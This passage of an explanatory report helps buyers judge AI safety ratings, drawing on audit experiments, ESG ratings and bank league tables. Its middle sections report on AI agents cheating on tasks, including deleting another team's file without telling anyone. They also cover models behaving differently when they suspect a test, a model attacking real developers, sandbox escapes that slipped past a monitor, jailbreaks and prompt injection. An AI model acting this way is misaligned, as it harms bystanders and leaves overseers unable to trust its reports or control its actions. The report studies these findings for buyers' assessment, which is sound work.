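| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | At most 66% | At most 92% |

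The last row follows from the first two. If auditors passed every reading that was within the limit, 56 of every 85 passes under the old system were correct, and fewer if they failed some by mistake. For particulates alone, the ordinary audit was almost worthless, because a pass raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned than at plants that had hired them. The comparison is between reports from the same firm, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

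The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing wasn't randomised. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and go on inventing figures. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

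#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution did not clearly change. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants reduces the overall drop to between 0.11 and 0.14.

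More truthful audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, probably because those plants faced the harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may be due to chance.

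Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The measurements were also easier to repeat than most AI safety tests would be, because two chemists can sample the same chimney and compare numbers, while two AI auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

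### Ties between AI companies and their testers

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which outside organisations with no financial or governance ties to them had tested their flagship model before release. It then asked them to describe each tester's independence, including any commercial dependence on the company. Two companies answered the second question.

OpenAI listed three organisations as having no financial ties to it, namely the American and British government institutes and METR, a nonprofit. It did not include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, the three private organisations it credits with evaluating GPT-5.5, although it said that none of them had governance ties to it. OpenAI doesn't describe the financial ties, which may be just ordinary fees. It also gives all its testers free credits for using its models, which it does not regard as a financial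 incentive.

Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers, that the payments don't depend on their conclusions, and that it checks each tester's independence beforehand. It did not answer separately for the three firms it had named. Anthropic named only the British government institute and left the question about ties blank. Meta also left that question blank, though it had listed Scale AI among its eight testers. Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, so Scale AI did not fit the institute's description.

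Government institutes appear to have the fewest financial ties of any testers. But even a tester that takes no money from a company may need its goodwill. Brundage and colleagues point out that testing is voluntary and that access to the next model depends on good relations, which may discourage testers from publishing harsh findings. Gujarat's auditors did not need a plant's goodwill when researchers had assigned them to it.

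A tester may also have helped the company it later judges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert workshop whose participants thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and then audit it. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's safety framework and later graded it.

### Four levels of AI audit

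A supplier that calls its model "independently audited" may mean that an outsider spent three weeks sending the model questions, or that a team spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to distinguish such audits.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through its interface, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
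| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
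| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them about anything they can't see. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks would catch a company that had published only its best results. Level 3 is the first level designed to catch most deliberate concealment.

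In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said that no one was then doing better than level 1. They recommended it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate models and could gain work if audits became standard.

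They want auditors to look at whole companies because a sound report on one model can mislead. A company may protect its flagship model well while running a riskier version in-house or making one with weaker safeguards for a particular customer. A report can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. They therefore propose that each report list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. A hospital would need to check whether the version it is buying meets those conditions.

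#### Who else could pay

Organisations that assess AI currently live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the companies. Brundage and colleagues would require a different source of money for audits at level 3 and above. They mention several possibilities:

- insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk
- a pool run by a regulator, similar to the one that the researchers set up in Gujarat
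- businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, such as hospitals
- a levy on the industry, run by an industry body or an independent one

There is so little evidence that they don't choose between these, and the Gujarat test is one of the few they can cite. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

Insurers have the right incentive, but they are a doubtful source of money while some exclude AI-related harms from their policies. A levy can bring back the conflict of interest if the companies control the body that spends it. Mark, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an industry-funded regulator under government supervision, with a board seat for every member company. He acknowledges that the industry could capture it, but argues that any form of regulation faces this danger. A pool run by a regulator comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided that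 the regulator also assigns the auditors. If developers still chose them, the conflict would remain even though the fee came from the pool.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest limiting the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15%, which is hard to meet with so few leading AI developers. An auditor that worked for all nine companies in the AI Safety Index at equal fees, and for nobody else, would get 11% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Such a body would do part of what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

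#### Security and cost

An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or the details of a dangerous ability, and if several developers share an auditor, secrets could pass between competitors. Assigning auditors at random makes these risks harder to manage, because a company would have to open its systems to people it had not chosen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only a few of them see the most sensitive material. OpenMined has developed software that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test, but has tried it with Anthropic and the British institute only on small systems. A regulator could also limit the random draw to auditors that had passed a security check, which would protect secrets without letting the developer choose its auditor.

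Price is less of an obstacle for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. Brundage and colleagues concede that small startups might abandon products if they had to buy even the cheapest audit.

A shortage of auditors may be the bigger constraint. By one estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of advanced AI. METR told OpenAI that it would not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. If a law suddenly required many audits, auditors might meet the demand by doing them badly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, and longer assignments would also help here.

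### What Illinois will require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

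From January 1, 2028, a large developer, defined much as in California, must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give access to everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

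The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. This would give buyers information that raters who read only the framework can't provide. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, describe any material failures to comply, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report.

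Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. As in California, it may black out sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

| | Gujarat's ordinary audits | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
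|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Whether the fee can depend on the result | Yes, in practice | No, only on accuracy | No |
| Who repeats part of the work | Nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody |
| Who gets the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer |

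On the points the Gujarat experiment changed, Illinois's law is closer to the ordinary system. It bans linking the auditor's fee to the result, which removes the crudest pressure, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may soften their findings for this reason even when the fee is fixed. The law also doesn't specify whether an auditor that sells other services to the developer has a "financial interest" in the developer.

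Illinois has some advantages over Gujarat. Few companies are large enough to fall under the law, so journalists and rival auditors can read every report, and a lead auditor who signs a misleading one risks their reputation. The public will also be able to see when a developer changes auditors after a critical report, because each report lists the people who worked on it.

The arrangement may change before it starts. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a federal AI law, which DLA Piper cites as a sign that audits are being considered elsewhere. Illinois would let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own if the state judged the two equivalent and the federal standard included independent audits.

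Until the first Illinois reports appear, a hospital can ask its supplier directly who chose the auditor, what else the auditor sells to the company, and whether the company could stop the auditor from publishing. It should also ask how many other auditors the company approached and whether any began work but did not finish, because a published report leaves out auditors the company decided not to use.

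## Compare the rating with other ratings and with the models' behaviour

Few buyers can pay for an audit, but anyone can compare a rating with other people's results. If several raters put the same developer first and its models also behave well in independent tests, its good grade probably reflects something real. Disagreement between raters is harder to interpret. Investors face the same problem, because half a dozen firms may sell them different grades for the same company.

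### Why raters of the same company disagree

ESG ratings grade how companies handle environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters on 924 companies that all six covered. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Credit ratings from the big agencies correlate at more than 0.9. A correlation of 0.54 means that one rater's scores account for only about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in another's.

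To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%).** Raters assess the same thing differently. One may judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits.
- **Scope (38%).** Raters cover different things. One may count lobbying and another ignore it.
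- **Weights (6%).** Raters attach different importance to the same things.

A buyer can correct for differences in weights by reweighting the published parts, and for differences in scope by choosing the rating that covers what matters to them. Differences in measurement cause the most trouble because the buyer has to go back to the evidence to see which rater is right. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. It may be careful in all five, or its reputation may have helped. It is hard to tell because the reviewers' individual grades are secret.

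Investors might accept some disagreement between ratings if the scores tracked companies' conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?*, studied self-described ESG mutual funds in the United States from 2010 to 2018. These funds held companies with worse records of complying with labour and environmental laws than the same managers' other funds did. Companies that voluntarily disclosed more had higher ESG scores, but the scores had no such link with compliance records or carbon emissions.

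A weak link with violations doesn't make every ESG score bad, because some raters set out to measure how far these matters threaten a company's profits. But it is a problem for an investor who reads the score as a record of good behaviour.

More disclosure may not make raters agree either. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, probably because they had more material to interpret differently. The new AI disclosure laws could have the same effect at first. However, *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) found that the average of several ratings predicted later news about a company's ESG conduct. It predicted less well for companies the raters disagreed about, so it is worth checking whether raters agree.

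### Two AI companies in four ratings

OpenAI and xAI show how much an AI company's result can depend on the rating.

| Rating | Evidence from | What it mainly grades | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | Up to the end of 2024 | Published proof that a company kept its voluntary commitments | 83%, first of 16 | Not covered, as it had made no such commitments |
| SaferAI's framework scores | 2025 | The text of the safety framework | 33%, second of 12 | 16%, joint eighth of 12 |
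| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2025 | How much a company discloses | 35 out of 100, against an average of 40 | 14 out of 100, joint last of 13 |
| AI Safety Index | Up to June 2026 | Documents, conduct and some tests of models | C, second of 9 | F, seventh of 9 |

OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study but 33% from SaferAI, although both marked documents that the company had published. Most of the gap comes from how they scored those documents. The White House study asked yes-or-no questions and SaferAI used a seven-step scale, so a company that covered every point only partially could get 100% from the first and 25% from the second. OpenAI's 35 on the transparency index reflects a difference in scope, since the index counts matters such as the size of the training data, which have little to do with safety testing.

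The order of the companies is much more stable than their scores. Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ranking and the AI Safety Index, and the two orders differ only in that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The rank correlation, which compares positions and ignores the size of the gaps, is 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders match at least this well, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time.

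The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two raters read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also uses the same four headings for safety frameworks as SaferAI. If a good grade raises a hospital's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%, a second good grade from an equally accurate rater using separate evidence would raise it to 94%. If the second rater only repeated the first one's reading of the same system card, the estimate should stay at 80%.

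### How often the models cheat

Tests that outsiders run on the models give the most independent evidence available to the public. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

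*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Such behaviour would matter to a hospital that lets an agent tidy up its records.

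Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the test items private and pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also works for the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its customers, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's model ranked first. These ties hardly prove favouritism, since xAI is also a customer and did badly, but they are a reason to look for tests by someone else.

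#### Comparing the cheating rates with the index

The AI Safety Index puts these four companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI. If Google's better model represents it, the order on cheating is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI. The rank correlation comes from the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two positions. Anthropic and OpenAI each move one place and the others stay put, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google, then Google and xAI change places as well. The sum rises to 4 and the correlation falls to 0.6.

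A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when it covers only four companies. They can be ranked in 24 orders, four of which give 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. For 0.6 or more, the probability is five in 24. If Gray Swan's results had covered all nine companies in the index, a correlation of 0.6 or more would have come up by chance only about one time in twenty. Studies of Italy's legality rating could compare it with tens of thousands of public contracts, but no comparable data exists yet for AI ratings.

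The dates differ too. The index's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon date from mid-November, so part of any mismatch may reflect what the companies did in between. This gap isn't a serious problem for a buyer, because a company's grade is most useful if it predicts how the company's next models will behave.

The index gives each company a single grade, so it cannot show differences between models from the same company. Google has a C, but of three Google models, the worst cheated almost eight times as often as the best, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen was in between at 18.6%. A hospital that bought Gemini 3.8 Flash because of that C would get a model that cheated more often than xAI's, although xAI has an F.

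Small differences at the top of the tracker mean little. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated 1.1% of the time against Astra's 0.8%. Even if each model had been run 500 times, the difference would be one or two runs.

#### Other tests of the same companies

Two other recent tests cover most of the same companies. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has its own measure of cheating, CheatBench, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested safeguards against requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for each model. A universal jailbreak is a reusable trick that gets a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

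| Company | AI Safety Index score | Cheating, Gray Swan | Cheating, CheatBench | Universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) | 249 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
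| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) | 448 (Grok 4.5) |

FAR.AI's result, published on July 29, fits the index best and is also the closest to it in time. The index's two leading companies tied for first place in FAR.AI's test, and Google and xAI followed in the same order as in the index. This pattern would occur by chance one time in twelve. Finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while for the other two models FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding any. FAR.AI stresses that it used only publicly documented techniques, so finding none shows that a model meets a minimum standard, not that it is secure.

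The two tests of cheating seem to disagree about OpenAI, which came first on Gray Swan's test. On CheatBench, IT Brew names Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%, as the runner-up to Anthropic's model, so any OpenAI model tested must have done worse than 39%. An earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also favoured Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates in cybersecurity tasks of 11.4% to 14.1% for OpenAI's models and 7.8% to 9.1% for Anthropic's.

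The companies' models cheat in different ways, which may explain some of this. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Anthropic's Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their sandbox, the closed environment they were meant to stay in. A test that offers more opportunities for one kind of cheating will make the company whose models favour the other kind look better. These testers therefore have the same measurement problem as the ESG raters, even though they observe behaviour instead of interpreting documents.

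Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep a model from cheating. A hospital that writes careful instructions may see less cheating than in any of these tests.

The models rank in yet another order on the tracker's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A hospital that wants a model to read emails from strangers might reasonably prefer one of these Google models to the models at the top of the cheating table.

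The tests support the index's large gap between xAI and the top two companies, but they don't support choosing Anthropic over OpenAI because of a difference of 0.38 grade points. AISI found that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its models, not only on how capable they are.

### When the model suspects a test

Some models behave as if they know they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

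A model's test results can look too good if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs when it takes the task for real work but in only 2% when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of test runs. Its measured cheating rate will be 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). A rival that cheats in 8% of runs whether or not it suspects a test will look about twice as bad, although it would cheat less than half as often in real work.

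The bias can also go the other way, if a model does something harmful because it thinks no real people are involved. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked two real software developers who were not part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent created fake accounts and pressed a developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

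*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express (*UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*), the attack rate did not fall when AISI changed the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

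Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Buyers can do the same, and give less weight to good results from a model that suspected a test.

#### Cheating that the tester misses

A tester also has to notice the cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but a model that uses a different one may still go undetected.

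Asking a model about its own behaviour doesn't help much. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and in fewer than half of cases they described what they had done as wrong. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described the action as allowed.

AISI's December tests suggest that detection is getting harder. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one test in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all the attempts where escaping required the most complicated actions.

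AISI's 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 45%). Leaving those runs out is defensible, because AISI wanted to know how well a monitor works against a model that does try. A rater who wants to know how often the model would escape unnoticed should use the 16%. Both numbers describe a pre-release version with its safeguards off, which customers would not get.

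If models get better at hiding their cheating, the measured cheating rate will fall on any benchmark that relies on a reader to spot it, even if the models cheat just as much. A buyer who sees such a rate fall should ask whether the tester can show that it still detects cheating as reliably as before.

### Results that developers choose to submit

Developers can improve a model's position on a leaderboard by choosing which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4.

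Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 20 points above its true level. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the lead may reflect a real difference. Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any safety test that a developer can run privately as often as it wants.

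Testers can limit this with rules. Scale AI's *SEAL LLM Leaderboards* list a model only if its developer is seeing the test prompts for the first time, because a developer that has already seen them could train on them. Gray Swan runs the models itself and publishes every result, so a developer can't hold back a bad one. However, it has reports on 78 models but tested only 20 for cheating and 54 for misuse safeguards, and a buyer can't assume that a model missing from one list would have done as well as the models on it.

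#### Does keeping the questions secret help?

Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on the answers, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures what a buyer needs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a simulated market of six developers, 51 groups of customers, an organisation that runs the benchmarks, news media, a regulator and four types of investor. AI models make the institutions' decisions, such as how a developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work.

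In Dave and colleagues' simulation, each developer has a true level of ability in six areas, including coding, communication and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some luck, and only the developer's best score so far counts. Nobody can see the exact weights, but developers gradually learn which spending raises their scores. Whether customers are satisfied depends on the developer's level in the abilities they need. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to the benchmark.

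The gap opens when the benchmark's weights differ from customers' needs and developers find that spending on the benchmark raises scores faster than spending on customers does. This can happen without any developer intending to deceive. On average, the simulated benchmarks give too much weight to reasoning and coding. They give too little weight to communication early in a run, and too little to safety later, when organisations make up more of the customers.

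Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its value to the buyer for most benchmarks but widened it for a few. For example, a model might score 90 for coding and 50 for safety. If a hospital's needs are 30% coding and 70% safety, the model is worth 62 to the hospital. A public benchmark that is 70% coding and 30% safety gives it 78, which is 16 points too high. A private version that is half coding and half safety gives it 70, which reduces the excess to 8 points. If the private version happens to be 80% coding, the score is 82 and the excess grows to 20.

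The simulation doesn't show how large the effect is in the real market. Dave and colleagues chose many of its settings by hand, the gap partly follows from how they built it, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. But the two-ability example doesn't depend on the simulation. A buyer can apply it by asking a tester what share of the questions concerns the behaviour the buyer cares about, even if the questions are secret.

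### Why a long list of incidents may be a good sign

Incidents in real use seem to avoid all these problems because they happen outside tests, as when a model deletes someone's files. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, now publish cases of their agents misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, 2026.

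A rater who only counted cases would mark OpenAI down for its list. The number of published incidents depends on how many there were, what share of them the company noticed and what share of those it published. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, notices 19 and publishes them all, while another has 60, notices 30 and publishes six. Judged by published incidents, the second developer would look about three times safer, even though it had three times as many incidents.

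Publication alone doesn't make OpenAI's record good, because a company can publish a lot and still be slow to do so. In June 2026 one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of this until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

An outsider who watches all the models under similar conditions can get a very different count from the companies' own. In July, AISI ran cybersecurity tests on seven models, with 122 attempts in total. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published cases also number 19, but this is a coincidence. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model started hacking outside systems during an evaluation.

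| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the company published itself | 19 | 3 |
| Unsanctioned actions that AISI found in July 2026 | 2 | 17 |

The two rows are counts of different things. The companies' own lists cover different periods and uses, while AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's 19 actions also came from only 10 attempts, and iTnews doesn't give the number of attempts per model, so 17 and 2 can't be turned into rates from its report. But a rater who had only the companies' own lists would conclude that OpenAI's agents misbehave more, and AISI's count doesn't support that.

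A rater would do better to grade openness and conduct separately. A company would then earn credit for publishing an incident, and the incident would count against its conduct only if the rater had looked equally hard for incidents at its competitors. The index's reviewers partly did this for the incident that Alibaba's own researchers disclosed.

Users can also report incidents without the company's help. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI model sorted them by type and severity, and rated 3.4% as severe and about 41% as negligible. Nobody has verified the complaints. Given the sites they come from, programmers probably wrote most of them, so the problems a hospital might have will hardly appear. Comparing developers would also require knowing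 how many people use each agent, since a popular agent that rarely misbehaves can attract more complaints than an obscure one that often does.

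## Find out whether buyers can act on the rating

An accurate rating doesn't help buyers who never see it, misread it or can't practically change supplier. AI safety ratings are too new for anyone to have traced their effect on purchases. Britain, however, has ranked its banks on service since 2018 and requires them to show customers the results. Los Angeles did something similar with restaurant hygiene, and economists still dispute what it achieved.

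### Britain's compulsory bank rankings

In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of retail banking. According to *Have satisfaction scores improved service quality in banking for UK consumers?*, an article by the consumer organisation Which?, the four largest banks held 70% of people's main current accounts, and only 3% of customers had switched banks in 2015. The CMA decided against breaking up the banks and tried to get their customers to shop around. One of its measures was a league table of service quality, and its *Banks scored on quality of service* announced the first results on August 15, 2018.

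The scheme works like this:

1. Every bank above a certain size has to take part. In Great Britain the threshold is 150,000 personal or 20,000 business current accounts.
2. The bank gives customers' details to a market research company, as the CMA's *Directions issued to Starling Bank about breaches of the Retail Banking Order* explain.
3. The company asks those customers how likely they are to recommend the bank to a friend, a relative or another business. It asks separately about online and mobile services, branches and overdrafts. The score is the percentage who answer "extremely" or "very" likely.
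4. Every six months, the bank must display the results prominently in its branches, on its website and in its app.

A bank can't refuse to take part and doesn't write the answers, so this rating avoids two of the main weaknesses of the AI safety ratings. But the bank still supplies the list of customers, and a bank that left out the unhappy ones would get a better score.

The CMA reported that the research company Ipsos surveyed 16,046 personal customers in Great Britain for the August 2023 table. Monzo and Starling, two banks that operate mainly through an app, came first and second, and Virgin Money and Royal Bank of Scotland shared last place. Barclays says the survey covers about 1,000 personal customers of each bank a year. At that sample size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. A gap between two banks is likely to be more than chance only if it is about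 3.5 points or larger, so banks near each other in the table can be tied. In February 2026 Monzo and Starling were top again, but their lead over Nationwide in third place was not statistically significant, according to a footnote in Lloyds Banking Group's *Response to the CMA Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026).

Customers seem to understand the score's limits. Research for the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, found that they considered the recommendation question a useful starting point but wanted reassurance about the quality of the information (*Understanding views on current account indicators*).

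#### Banks that broke the rules

In August 2023 the CMA published letters to the Co-operative Bank and NatWest, which had both failed to publish up-to-date scores during certain periods. An out-of-date poster is worse than a missing one if the bank has since dropped down the table, because customers have no reason to doubt it.

The CMA has also issued formal directions to Starling for breaching the part of the order that covers the rankings. The notice cites the duty to give customer details to the survey company, which needs them to produce the rankings. Starling ranked near the top in 2023 and the Co-operative Bank ranked second from last for business accounts, so a wish to hide bad results can't explain all the breaches.

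The display of scores is the only part of the scheme that most customers could come across without looking for it, so a rating that relies on display needs someone to check that the scores are displayed. Santander UK regards failures such as not displaying the scores prominently enough in a branch as technical, and says that other regulators concentrate on conduct likely to cause harm. That is a fair description when the failure is one poster in one branch.

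#### Did service improve?

If the rankings worked as intended, customers would move to better banks and the others would have to improve. Which? combined all the results from August 2018 to February 2022 and found no significant change in average satisfaction. The top banks' scores did not improve either, staying between 79% and 89%. Satisfaction with branches fell slightly.

Which? took flat customer satisfaction as a sign that the rankings were not having the desired effect, but cautioned that it could not tell the cause. Customers may have ignored the scores, or they may have come to expect more from their banks.

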